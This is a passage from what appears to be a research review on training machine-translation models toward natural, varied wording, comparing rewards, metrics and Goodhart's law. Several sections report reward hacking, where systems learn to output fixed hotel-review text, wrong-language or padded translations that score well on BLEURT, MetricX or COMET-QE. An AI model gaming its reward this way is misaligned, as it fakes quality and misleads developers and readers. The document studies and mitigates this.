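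Even with the reward for meaning, the two proxies stopped rising together. MTLD rose during the first 1,000 training steps and then levelled off, while the classifier scores generally kept rising. Lai and colleagues reported their results at 5,000 steps, but the decision to continue past the first 1,000 would have depended on which proxy was being tracked.

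## Combining several rewards, and how scores for meaning are gamed

A developer can also reward diversity directly. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026) did this in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, training the open language model Qwen3-14B to translate fiction between English and Turkish and between English and German.

They first fine-tuned the model on 50,000 Turkish–English or 30,000 German–English sentence pairs, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more. For each source sentence, the model samples eight translations. Training makes a translation more probable if its reward is above the average for the eight and less probable if it is below. Unlike Lai and colleagues' formula, this method therefore discourages bad translations.

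### How the diversity reward works

The reward has four parts:

reward = 0.3 · BLEU + 0.4 · COMET + 0.2 · diversity + 0.1 · length

The length term is −|ln(words in the translation / words in the human translation)|, and it never goes below −2. A translation twice as long as the human one gets about −0.7, and so does one half as long. The researchers added this term because translations grew much longer in their early experiments. Longer text contains more distinct word pairs, so the extra length raised the diversity reward even though it made the translations worse.

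The researchers tried two diversity terms, and both compare the eight translations of a sentence with one another. The leave-one-out reward starts from D, the number of distinct word pairs in all eight translations divided by the total number of word pairs. A program then recalculates D without the translation it is scoring:

leave-one-out reward = 0.5 + 5 · (D with the translation − D without it)

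The program clips the result to between 0 and 1. The other version, the Self-BLEU reward, is 1 minus the average BLEU score between the translation and each of the other seven.

Suppose seven of the translations read "He closed the old door" and the eighth reads "He shut the ancient gate". Eight of the group's 32 word pairs are distinct, so D is 0.25. Without the eighth translation, D would be 4/28, or 0.14, so that translation gets the maximum reward of 1. Each of the other seven gets 0.32. The Self-BLEU reward would be roughly 0.9 for the eighth translation and 0.1 for the rest.

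"He ate the purple cheese" would get the same diversity reward as "He shut the ancient gate". Only BLEU and COMET penalize the cheese sentence. With Self-BLEU, the unusual translation gains about 0.15 in total reward over the others, while a drop of 0.2 in both BLEU and COMET would lower its reward by 0.14. A unique translation can lose a good deal of accuracy and still score as high as the others.

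Diversity in this reward means variety among alternative translations of one sentence. The researchers report the type-token ratio, Yule's I and MTLD, which measure variety within one finished text, where each source sentence has a single translation. The two kinds of variety are linked only indirectly, because a model could produce eight very different versions of every sentence while its most probable translations used the same plain words throughout a novel.

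### What the diversity reward changed

To isolate the effect of the diversity reward, the researchers trained the model again with that reward set to zero. Each cell shows the result without the diversity reward, then the result with the Self-BLEU reward.

| Direction | MTLD | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | 128 / 145 | 21.6 / 21.1 | 0.806 / 0.806 | 0.818 / 0.820 |
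| German to English | 114 / 127 | 28.5 / 27.6 | 0.792 / 0.789 | 0.789 / 0.791 |
| English to German | 173 / 193 | 20.8 / 19.7 | 0.777 / 0.778 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| English to Turkish | 916 / 1,086 | 10.3 / 9.0 | 0.805 / 0.805 | 0.814 / 0.807 |

MTLD rose by 12% to 19%, and BLEU fell by about half a point to just over one. The learned scores barely changed, although the 0.007 drop in CometKiwi for Turkish is larger than the ±0.001 that the researchers mention. At this weight, the diversity reward seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all.

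The gain in diversity is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers trained each version only once. They also trained another version without a diversity reward, with almost the same balance among the other three terms. Its MTLD for English to German was 199, higher than the 193 with the diversity reward. For English to Turkish it was 202, compared with 916 for the version in the table. In the two directions into English, the diversity reward beat both versions without it, so the gain there is more credible.

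A few translations that repeat the same phrases over and over could explain the erratic Turkish scores. A 12,000-word text with an MTLD of 1,100 has only about 11 segments. Another 500 words of repeated phrases could add 50 ten-word segments and lower the MTLD to about 205, while the type-token ratio would fall only from 0.457 to 0.439. This is a guess, but the actual type-token ratios for Turkish differ by about that much.

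Much of the gain in vocabulary variety also restored what fine-tuning on human translations had removed. For Turkish to English, MTLD fell from 149 in the original Qwen model to 96 after fine-tuning, then rose to 145 after training with the Self-BLEU reward. For English to German, no version trained with rewards reached the original model's 204. But the reward-trained models beat the original in all four directions on BLEURT, a learned score that compares a translation with a reference and was not part of the reward. So the full training probably improved the translations, and vocabulary variety ended up close to where it started in three directions.

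The researchers also varied the weight of the Self-BLEU reward for English to Turkish.

| Weight on diversity | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi | Type-token ratio | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 0.805 | 0.814 | – | 916 |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.432 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.457 | 1,086 |
| 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.801 | 0.794 | 0.456 | 182 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.445 | 958 |

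At a weight of 0.6, the model clearly lost accuracy. BLEU was nearly two-thirds lower than at 0.2, and CometKiwi was 0.087 lower. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör call this run a warning against reward hacking. The extra reward went to translations that differed from one another, but it did not make the vocabulary of the text as a whole more varied. Both the type-token ratio and MTLD were lower than at 0.2.

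CometKiwi fell at every step, while COMET, which was part of the reward, stayed almost level until the last one. The researchers lowered the weights on BLEU and COMET in most runs to make room for diversity, which may explain some of the decline. They have not yet had people judge the translations, so we don't know whether readers would notice the smaller drops or enjoy the wider vocabulary.

### Naturalness as one reward among many

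Developers of larger translation models have begun to include naturalness among several rewards. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* lists five rewards. MetricX estimates a translation's overall error without using a reference. A language model fine-tuned on human MQM ratings marks individual errors and their severity. chrF measures character overlap with references written by another language model. A general reward covers abilities such as reasoning and following instructions. The last reward comes from a naturalness judge, a copy of the base model instructed to excuse unnatural phrases if the source is also unnatural.

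The naturalness judge and the MQM model each mark particular phrases, and training penalizes only the words in those phrases. Lai and colleagues' classifier gave one score to a whole sentence, so a single awkward phrase lowered the reward for every word. Penalizing only the marked words should make it easier to correct awkward wording without changing the rest. But because the naturalness judge is a copy of the base model, it may well miss the base model's own translationese.

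The largest TranslateGemma model had a MetricX error of 3.09, down from 4.04 for the general-purpose Gemma 3 model it came from. COMET rose from 83.1 to 84.4, which is better evidence of improvement because COMET was not one of the rewards. Professional translators, using MQM, found fewer or less serious errors in seven of ten language pairs.

None of these figures measures naturalness separately. The MQM scores count awkward style together with mistranslations and omissions. The report gives no comparison with a model trained without the naturalness judge, so we can't tell what the judge contributed. Griebel and Underwood's classifier rated fewer paragraphs from TranslateGemma than from Google Translate as close to original English, so the judge did not solve the problem for old novels.

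In Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a language model scores each translation for accuracy, fluency (including naturalness and idiomatic usage), consistency, cultural appropriateness and readability. The reward is a weighted combination of these scores, so how well it protects meaning depends on the weights. If all five counted equally, a translation that lost two points for accuracy but gained one each for fluency, readability and cultural appropriateness would earn a higher reward.

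Tencent reports strong accuracy scores. On a difficult 2025 test set, its larger model scored 0.616 on XCOMET, a learned score related to COMET, compared with 0.551 for Google's much larger Gemini 3.0 Pro. Language experts gave the smaller model's translations between Chinese and English an average of 2.74 out of 4, and the best of five commercial translation services 2.69. The experts combined accuracy, fluency and idiom in one rating, so a gain in fluency could have hidden a loss of accuracy, or the reverse.

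### Learned scores reward some bad translations

All these systems rely on learned scores to protect meaning, and training can exploit those scores too. In one of their extra English-to-Turkish runs, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör raised the weight on COMET to 0.5 and cut the weight on BLEU to 0.1. The resulting system had the highest COMET score among their Turkish systems, 0.807. But it scored only 0.790 on CometKiwi and 0.616 on BLEURT, which were not part of the reward, well below the main system's 0.807 and 0.632.

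Much worse failures are possible. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained small English–German systems to raise one score at a time. When they used BLEURT, the system learned to translate all kinds of English sentences into the same few lines of German praising a hotel's location and its helpful staff. The two most common versions made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. The BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero.

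BLEURT compares a translation only with the reference, not the source. The hotel text scored 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.90 when the reference was just the letter "a". Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the training data, which made such sentences easy for the system to produce. BARTScore, another learned score, failed similarly, rewarding a German–English system for repeating "Mallorca!". COMET was more robust, though BLEU fell by 15% when the researchers trained the English–German system on it.

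Giving the scoring model the source does not solve the problem. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used COMET-QE, which compares the translation with the source and needs no reference. The method samples eight translations of each sentence and trains the system on the one with the highest score. In three of four set-ups, the reward kept rising while BLEURT fell for part or all of the training.

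For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, two faulty translations scored higher than a correct one. The correct English translation scored 2.84, while a version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. A German translation scored 4.58, although the task was to translate into English. Such errors were rare at first but spread rapidly late in training because the system kept learning from its own highest-scoring output.

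Newer scores have similar faults. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained LLaMAX, a language model that covers about a hundred languages, with reference-free MetricX as the only reward. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.7% before training to 92.4% afterwards.

In one case, MetricX gave an error of 2.05 to a Chinese translation that added a clause about athletes training without worrying about safety. It gave 2.36 to a Korean translation of the same sentence and 3.08 to an English paraphrase, which was not a translation. All three scores count as good on a scale that runs to 25. In an early experiment with a much smaller model, every output contained the translation twice. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, and Liu and colleagues think it treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly.

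*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that resembles the problem with naturalness classifiers. The researchers wanted to improve a small language model's translations of Chinese video subtitles. They trained a scoring model to tell these translations from better ones by GPT-4o, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. As the small model's training went on, the scoring model gave its translations higher and higher scores. Separate ratings by GPT-4o also rose at first, but then fell. The small model had started adding content that was not in the Chinese. The scoring model had been trained only on translations from before this training, so it scored the later ones unreliably.

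### Penalties for known errors

Developers can penalise errors they know about. He et al. rejected any translation that was in the wrong language or whose length was out of proportion to the source. In their worst case, a system for English, Ukrainian and Czech, average BLEURT had fallen from 59.4 to 41.4 without these rules, but it rose to 65.9 with them.

The researchers acknowledge that the rules can't catch an invented detail in a sentence of normal length. This is a serious gap when the goal is more natural translation, because most errors in the earlier experiments were similarly small: a dropped "already", an added "Germany", or a bicycle in place of a hike.

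### Matching words with the source

Liu and colleagues went further by checking how completely the words of the translation match those of the source. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of each word in context as a list of numbers, pairs source words with translation words of similar meaning. The word-alignment score is:

alignment = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of translation words that have a partner in the source, and R is the share of source words that have a partner in the translation. Added content lowers P, and omitted content lowers R. If a ten-word source and a ten-word translation have nine pairs, the score is 0.90. An invented five-word clause would lower P to 0.60 and the score to 0.72.

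The researchers multiplied this score by 20 and subtracted the MetricX error. Any translation in the wrong language got the worst possible MetricX score instead. The language check alone reduced wrong-language output to 4.0%, but average BLEU still fell from 17.3 before training to 13.0 because the translations were too long. Adding word alignment raised BLEU to 19.5 and reduced the average length from 79 tokens to 65, close to the human translations' average of 62.

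XCOMET failed to detect the problem with length. It gave an average of 71.9 to the system that had only the language check and 71.3 to the one that also had word alignment. The researchers tried several weights for word alignment, always keeping the language check:

| Weight on word alignment | BLEU | MetricX error (lower is better) | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 | 4.38 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 4.82 | 74.0 |
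| 10 | 19.2 | 5.17 | 73.4 |
| 15 | 19.6 | 5.15 | 72.9 |
| 20 | 19.7 | 5.27 | 72.5 |
| 25 | 16.7 | 5.35 | 71.1 |

Liu and colleagues chose a weight of 20 for the word-alignment reward because it gave the highest BLEU, and because training on learned scores can inflate them. But a weight of 5 achieved four-fifths of the gain in BLEU and had the best XCOMET score. A developer who wants natural wording has another reason to prefer the lower weight. Idiomatic translations often don't match the source word for word, so a strong alignment reward favours literal ones. For example, translating a three-word English idiom as a single French verb would lose points for the two unmatched words. Liu and colleagues did not combine the alignment reward with a naturalness reward, so nobody knows how much idiomatic wording the alignment reward would remove.

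### Combining scores that fail differently

BLEU is a crude measure, but hotel reviews and translations in the wrong language score near zero on it, so it is useful to combine with a learned score. In *Translation with Thought*, systems trained on COMET or CometKiwi alone began producing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. When the researchers rewarded BLEU and COMET together, both scores rose. This is weak evidence of better translation, because both were part of the reward, but BLEU did not collapse again.

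Li and colleagues give a clearer comparison. To keep the scoring model up to date, they retrained it on the system's latest translations and then trained the system again, for three rounds in all. GPT-4o's accuracy rating for the subtitles rose from 2.52 before training to 2.69 after the first round and 3.28 after the second. In the third round it fell to 3.06, although the CometKiwi score continued to rise.

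On English-to-Chinese news, where they had human references, they also trained the scoring model to predict a translation's BLEU score. With this addition, BLEU rose from 34.8 after the first round to 39.4 after the third, whereas it fell from 33.3 to 30.1 without it. CometKiwi also ended slightly higher with the addition, at 72.6 compared with 71.9.

Combining scores helps only if they have different weaknesses. COMET and CometKiwi were trained on similar human ratings, so both may give high scores to the same mistakes. Adding BLEU avoids this but brings back the bias toward the reference's wording. When Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör raised the diversity weight from 0.2 to 0.3 for English to Turkish and left the BLEU weight at 0.3, the BLEU score fell from 9.0 to 7.3. When they also raised the BLEU weight to 0.5, the score was 9.7. The BLEU and diversity rewards probably conflicted.

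### Which anchors help

The type of anchor matters as much as having one. Liu and colleagues used a light KL penalty to keep the system close to its starting point, but 92.4% of translations still came out in the wrong language when MetricX was the only reward. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör tested stronger KL penalties for English to Turkish. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.5 lowered the scores for both meaning (COMET from 0.805 to 0.767, CometKiwi from 0.807 to 0.795) and vocabulary variety (MTLD from 1,086 to 770).

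The ordinary loss on human translations has better support. It kept accuracy close to the base model's in the Dutch experiments, and Yan and colleagues report that adding it made training on learned scores more robust. But it needs human translations, which are scarce for many of the languages for which Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation.

### Held-out scores and human readers

A held-out score, one not used in training, can reveal that a system is exploiting its reward, but only if the score differs enough from the reward. In He and colleagues' worst case, training on COMET-QE raised COMET by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18.0. A developer who checked only COMET would have counted the collapse as a success. BLEURT worked well as a check here even though training on it had produced the hotel reviews, because a flawed score can still be a good check as long as the system hasn't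 learned to exploit its flaws.

Human comparisons confirmed that some of the repaired rewards improve translation. Professional translators judged the system from He and colleagues better than or tied with its starting point in 92.5% of English-to-Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese-to-English cases. For the system from Liu and colleagues, readers preferred the new translation in 51% of English-to-Kannada cases and the old one in about 10%. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the new translation in 42% of cases and the old one in about 24%.

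Human evaluators can also identify the kinds of mistake a reward has missed. In the TranslateGemma evaluation, the average MQM penalty for Japanese to English rose from 11.6 to 13.4, even though the training had combined five rewards. Translators had labelled each error, so the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* could trace the increase to mistranslated names, while other types of error had become less of a problem.

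## Whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Many of the losses described so far had causes that a developer could remove, such as careless sampling or a reward that a system can exploit. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue that even a system without these faults would have to give up some accuracy to become perfectly natural. They support this with a theorem adapted from work on restoring damaged images, and with experiments on recent translation systems.

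### How the theory defines accuracy and naturalness

In this theory, accuracy means a system's average score on any metric, such as BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi or MetricX, that compares a translation with its source, a human reference or both.

In this theory, naturalness is a property of a system's output as a whole, not of individual sentences. In principle, a developer could measure it by having the system translate a large, typical set of texts, then comparing how often each possible text occurs in the output and in original text. The closer the two distributions are, the more natural the system is. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could reliably tell its output from original text. Developers choose which original text to compare against, because natural wording for a contract differs from natural wording for a novel.

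A system can be perfectly natural without translating anything. If it ignores its input and outputs a random piece of original text, the two distributions match exactly, but the system is useless. Flamich and colleagues therefore ask how accurate a system can be at a given level of naturalness:

A(N) = the highest accuracy of any system whose naturalness is at least N

N is the distance from original text with a minus sign in front, so 0 is perfect and negative numbers are less natural.

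### What the theorem proves

The first proved property is that A(N) never rises as N rises. Requiring more naturalness rules out some systems and adds none, so the best remaining system can't be more accurate than the previous best.

The second is that the curve is concave, so it never falls below a straight line between two of its points. This holds for any convex measure of distance, which includes most standard ones. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each sentence, whether an accurate system or a natural one translates it. The accuracy of this mixture is exactly halfway between the two, and its distance from original text is at most halfway. The best possible system at that level of naturalness must be at least as accurate as the mixture. Each step toward naturalness therefore reduces accuracy by at least as much as the previous step of the same size.

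Neither property proves any loss, because a flat line has both. To get a strict trade-off, Flamich and colleagues assume that the original text is independent of the translation data. The most accurate system will produce a particular mix of texts, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that mix matched original text exactly. A developer could force a match by making the accurate system's output the standard for natural English, but then the standard would differ between translations from German and translations from Japanese.

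This assumption is reasonable, but the argument also relies on there being only one most accurate system. Suppose English has two equally good words for something, and people writing originally in English use the first 70% of the time. Systems that use the first word 50%, 70% or 100% of the time are equally accurate, so a system can match that 70% rate without losing any meaning. Part of the curve may therefore be flat, especially where systems differ only in their choice among true synonyms.

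A score may still show a loss. Suppose human translators also use the first word 70% of the time, and the score gives credit only when the system's word matches the reference. A system that always writes the first word scores 0.70. One that copies the human proportions scores 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, although its translations are just as correct. The theorem covers any score of this general type, so a trade-off in the score does not necessarily mean a loss of meaning.

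Differences in subject matter also complicate the argument, as they may have for the Dutch classifiers. English translations of German news will mention Bavaria more often than original English news does, and under the theory, that difference counts as unnaturalness. Comparing the translations with original text on similar subjects would reduce the problem.

### A worked example

Flamich and colleagues use the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" to show how accuracy and naturalness can conflict. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, which *Lehrerin* specifies. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd. Japanese honorifics cause a similar problem, because an English translation that spelled out every social relationship would be very unnatural.

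Some invented numbers show how the curve works. Suppose half of the German sentences have *Lehrerin*, and "my teacher" is a complete translation for the other half. Suppose also that original English marks the teacher's gender in 2% of such sentences. Accuracy is the share of translations that keep all the information, and distance is the gap between how often the system marks gender and that 2%.

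| Share of *Lehrerin* sentences marked "female" | Share of all output marked | Distance from original English | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 4% | 2% | 0 | 0.52 |

A system that marks every *Lehrerin* as female is perfectly accurate but far from English usage. One that matches English usage exactly gets only 52% of the sentences fully right. In between, accuracy is 0.52 plus the distance from English usage, so A(N) = 0.52 − N, and each equal step toward English usage lowers accuracy by the same amount.

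The size of the loss depends on how the developer scores a missing gender. Here it counts as a full error. If it counted as a tenth of one, accuracy at a distance of 0 would be 0.952. A system that translates whole paragraphs might avoid the loss by writing "my teacher" and then "she" in the next sentence.

### The theorem does not give the size of the loss

Flamich and colleagues expect the trade-off to be mild between similar languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and stronger between distant ones, such as German and Japanese, but the theorem gives no figure for any pair.

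For images, the loss of accuracy has a limit. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved the original theorem for programs that restore blurred or noisy images. A program that minimises the average squared error produces an average of all the plausible originals, which looks blurred. A program that picks one plausible original at random, in proportion to its probability, produces images with exactly the right statistics. Its average squared error is twice the minimum, so perfect realism never requires a larger error than that.

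This limit applies only to squared error, and no one has proved an equivalent for translation scores. The method wouldn't carry over directly either, because picking at random from plausible human translations would reproduce the style of human translation, including its translationese, rather than that of text originally written in the target language.

### The experiment with 1,024 candidates

Nobody can search through every possible translation system, so Flamich and colleagues approximated the curve. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to produce 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the 2024 WMT test set. They measured accuracy with chrF or COMET, and naturalness by how predictable each translation was to Gemma 2, a smaller language model. Then they picked the candidate with the highest combined score:

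combined score = accuracy + β · (log-probability of the translation / its length in tokens)

This picks the most accurate candidate when β is close to zero and the most predictable one when β is very large. Averaging the scores of the chosen translations at each of many values of β gave a concave curve in which accuracy fell as naturalness rose, as the theorem predicts.

The curve's shape is weak evidence for the theorem, though, because the procedure guarantees it. Picking the best candidates by a weighted sum of any two scores and varying the weight always produces a concave curve on which one score falls as the other rises. The curve shrinks to a single point only if the same candidates are best on both scores. The experiment does show that the two scores often favoured different translations.

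Flamich and colleagues also point out that their curve is too optimistic, because they picked the best candidate separately for every sentence with the human reference available, which no working system can do. All the systems entered in the 2024 competition fell below the curve, and those that human evaluators ranked highest were closest to it.

### Human scores for real systems

The human evaluations from the same competition are better evidence, since they don't rely on a language model to measure how good the German is. For English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese, Flamich and colleagues divided the errors evaluators had marked into accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, and fluency errors, such as bad grammar and awkward style.

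Accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but among the best, the more accurate systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly in German and Chinese. An entry from the translation company Unbabel had the best automatic scores, but evaluators preferred other systems. Its accuracy was strong but its fluency was weaker, which Flamich and colleagues attribute to its developers optimising it for COMET.

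Some of this opposition between accuracy and fluency comes from looking only at the best systems. If no system in a group beats another on both qualities, the more accurate of any two must be the less fluent. Almost any competition has such a group, so the pattern fits the theorem but could also appear among systems that are all far from the theoretical limit.

In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of systems in five WMT evaluations from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of pairs, one system was more accurate and the other was more fluent. In the rest, the less accurate system was also less fluent.

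### Different translations of the same sentence

Comparing whole systems can hide a conflict between accuracy and fluency in translations of individual sentences. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, found that accuracy and fluency are positively correlated across a large collection of translations, at 0.39 in the WMT data. Yet for most source sentences, the more accurate translations tended to be less fluent. This kind of reversal, called Simpson's paradox, can arise because translations of easy sentences are both more accurate and more fluent than translations of hard ones.

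They give three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", each with a score of up to 25 derived from human error marking.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| *Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches* | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| *Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt* | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| *Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus* | 25.0 | 23.0 |

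The first uses "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The third uses the right verb in a past tense that suits formal writing. The second is a good compromise and has the highest total. But the conflict among these three translations may be avoidable, since a freer version, such as *Ich habe Ihnen den Kaufpreis des Buches erstattet* ("I refunded you the price of the book"), might well score high on both.

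Lim and colleagues also explain why a conflict should appear among good translations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a translation given its source is proportional to two probabilities multiplied together:

p(translation | source) ∝ p(source | translation) · p(translation)

The first factor on the right is a rough measure of accuracy, because it is high when a reader could reconstruct the source from the translation. The second is a rough measure of fluency. If a translator chooses among versions that are about equally good overall, the product is nearly constant, so a version that is higher on one factor must be lower on the other. The conflict between accuracy and fluency therefore comes partly from comparing only translations of similar overall quality.

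These probabilities also predict poorly where people see a conflict. Lim and colleagues expected the sentences with the strongest conflict between the two probabilities to have the strongest conflict in the human scores, but the correlation between the two measures was practically zero.

Griebel and Underwood found only a tiny conflict between natural grammar and CometKiwi scores in translated novels. The conflict was strongest in paragraphs of 61 to 100 words, but even there the correlation was −0.125, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in either ranking. The comparison pools paragraphs from many sources, so by Lim and colleagues' reasoning it could understate the conflict between alternative translations of the same paragraph.

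### Predictable text and varied text

The experiment with 1,024 candidates measured naturalness by how predictable the text was, which can conflict with lexical diversity. Rare words are harder to predict, so a system that replaces common words with apt but rarer ones will tend to score higher on diversity but lower on naturalness.

The example of the two equally good words shows the problem. A standard measure of unpredictability is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of each word in original text. A system that always writes the word with a probability of 0.7 scores 0.36, while one that uses both words in the same proportions as original text scores 0.61. If lower is better, the monotonous system beats original text itself. Flamich and colleagues give the general reason:

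average unpredictability = distance from original text + variety of the system's output

Here distance is KL divergence and variety is entropy. A system can therefore improve its score by becoming less varied, without getting closer to original text.

For the experiment, they therefore measured naturalness by the gap between the average predictability of a system's output and that of original text. The monotonous system has a gap of 0.25, and the matching one has none. In their data, however, original German news was more predictable than every system's output, so greater predictability always counted as greater naturalness.

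That result may be compatible with Freitag and colleagues' finding that original German news has a more varied vocabulary than translations do. The two studies used different texts, but both findings could be true of the same text, because a writer can use many different words and still put each one where readers expect it. Predictability and diversity would then be separate features of natural writing, and a developer who tried to increase only one could damage the other.

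A system's output can become too predictable as well as too diverse. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tested models that rewrite AI-generated text in a human style and measured perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Human writing scored 23.7 and two versions of the BART model scored 26.7 and 27.2, but Mistral-7B scored 9.0. A difference in register may explain some of that gap, but text so much more predictable than human writing does not closely resemble it.

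Earlier work on text generation supports the same conclusion. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) links the dullness of high-probability text to its low information content. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that text seems human when its information content is close to the average for natural language. The human level of information content, like the human level of diversity, is therefore a better target than the maximum or minimum.

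### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

A system's loss of accuracy is avoidable if another system could be just as natural and more accurate. If no such system is possible, the loss is unavoidable, and the system lies on the curve that marks the highest possible accuracy at each level of naturalness. Nobody knows where this curve is, so we can't show that a system has reached it, but we can show that a system is below it by finding another that is better on both measures.

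By this test, much of the loss in the Dutch novels was avoidable. Lai and colleagues' best reward-trained system had a more varied vocabulary than the rewritten translations and much less error. Tagging brought diversity closer to the human level than reranking did, also with far less error. Even the base model was below the curve, since the reward-trained system was more varied with no measurable loss of accuracy. Riley and colleagues' untagged French system was probably below the curve too, because training with tags improved both accuracy and fluency.

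That leaves reward training and the smaller dose of tagging. Tagging came closer to human diversity, and the classifier for original Dutch also rated its translations as more natural, but they were slightly less accurate. Neither system is better in both naturalness and accuracy, so some of the loss of accuracy could be unavoidable. It could also reflect the limits of two small models that translate one sentence at a time, in which case a stronger system might beat both.

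### Accuracy scores that also measure fluency

This test needs separate measurements of accuracy and naturalness, but the usual accuracy scores don't fully separate the two. Shayegh and colleagues compared pairs in which one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. COMET ranked the more accurate system higher in 67% of these pairs, CometKiwi in 72% and MetricX in 64%. In the remaining pairs, roughly a third, they ranked the more fluent system higher.

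Better fluency can therefore hide a loss of accuracy. Shayegh and colleagues compared translations of the same sentence that were equally fluent but differed in accuracy, and then translations that were equally accurate but differed in fluency. On average, the MetricX error changed by 0.38 for each accuracy penalty point and by 0.26 for each fluency penalty point. If a new system had one more penalty point for accuracy and one and a half fewer for fluency, its MetricX error would stay about the same. The Dutch reward-trained system could therefore have lost a little accuracy without any change in its scores. These figures come from WMT texts, and the ratio between them may be different for novels.

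A score based only on naturalness can also look like a good measure of overall quality. Shayegh and colleagues trained one to predict fluency from the translation alone, without the source text. When one system was both more accurate and more fluent, the score ranked it higher in 84% of pairs, but when accuracy and fluency conflicted, it ranked the less accurate system higher in 78% of pairs. A developer who tested such a score mainly on weak systems, where accuracy and fluency rise together, might not notice the problem.

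The way researchers choose automatic scores also favors accuracy. WMT ranks these scores each year by how well they reproduce human rankings of translation systems. Across the systems in the five evaluations, the variance in accuracy was about three times the variance in fluency, so scores that track accuracy had an advantage. Shayegh and colleagues made a more balanced test by combining real translations into artificial systems that differed widely in either accuracy or fluency. On this test, the largest CometKiwi model fell from first place to seventh, while a version of MetricX they had trained rose from seventh to third.

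It is unclear whether the original imbalance is a mistake. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, point out that nobody knows the true mix of translation systems in the world, so there is no neutral balance to restore. They also found that the artificial systems were unrealistic. Their alternative keeps the real systems but gives some more weight than others, until accuracy accounts for a chosen share of the differences:

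β = variance in accuracy / (variance in accuracy + variance in fluency)

This β is unrelated to the weight in the experiment with 1,024 candidates. Based on the variances in the 2025 study, β ranged from about 0.69 to 0.88 across the five evaluations. Changing β reordered the MetricX and XCOMET models in the 2023 Chinese-to-English ranking but left the 2024 English-to-German ranking largely stable.

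Shayegh and Kazemi suggest that people who need a score for a particular use, such as technical manuals or novels, start with a few pairs of translations, each with one slightly more accurate and one slightly more fluent. They can decide which translation they prefer in each pair, then adjust β until the test favours scores that rate their preferred translations higher.

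## What the case shows about optimising a proxy

Nobody can compute how good a translation is, so developers rely on proxies such as MTLD, a classifier's probability or COMET. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The translation evidence fits some of them much better than others.

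### Selecting on a noisy score

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for errors that happened to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The team will probably be better than a random one, but not as good as its height suggests.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve:

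expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) · V / (V + E)

V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. A candidate two units above average on the proxy is then expected to be one unit above average in true quality, with the other unit due to error. If the variance of the error is three times that of true quality, the expected gain in quality is only half a unit.

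Under these assumptions, noise of this kind can make the result worse than its score predicts, but expected quality still always rises with the score. Halving every score would predict quality more accurately, but the same candidate would still come first.

When a naturalness classifier does the selecting, the formula describes what happens to naturalness. Accuracy depends on how the two qualities are related among the candidates for a sentence. In the simplest model, with both measured in standard deviations, it is:

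expected accuracy = average accuracy + r · (naturalness score − average score)

Here r is the correlation between accuracy and the classifier's score. The top-scoring candidate of ten typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Its expected accuracy equals the average for the ten if r is zero, and is 0.3 standard deviations below that average if r is −0.2. A classifier that ignores the source therefore protects meaning only if accurate candidates also look more natural. But Lim and colleagues found that for most sentences the more accurate translations were less fluent. Training the classifier on more Dutch books would reduce its errors about naturalness, but it still wouldn't compare the translation with the English source.

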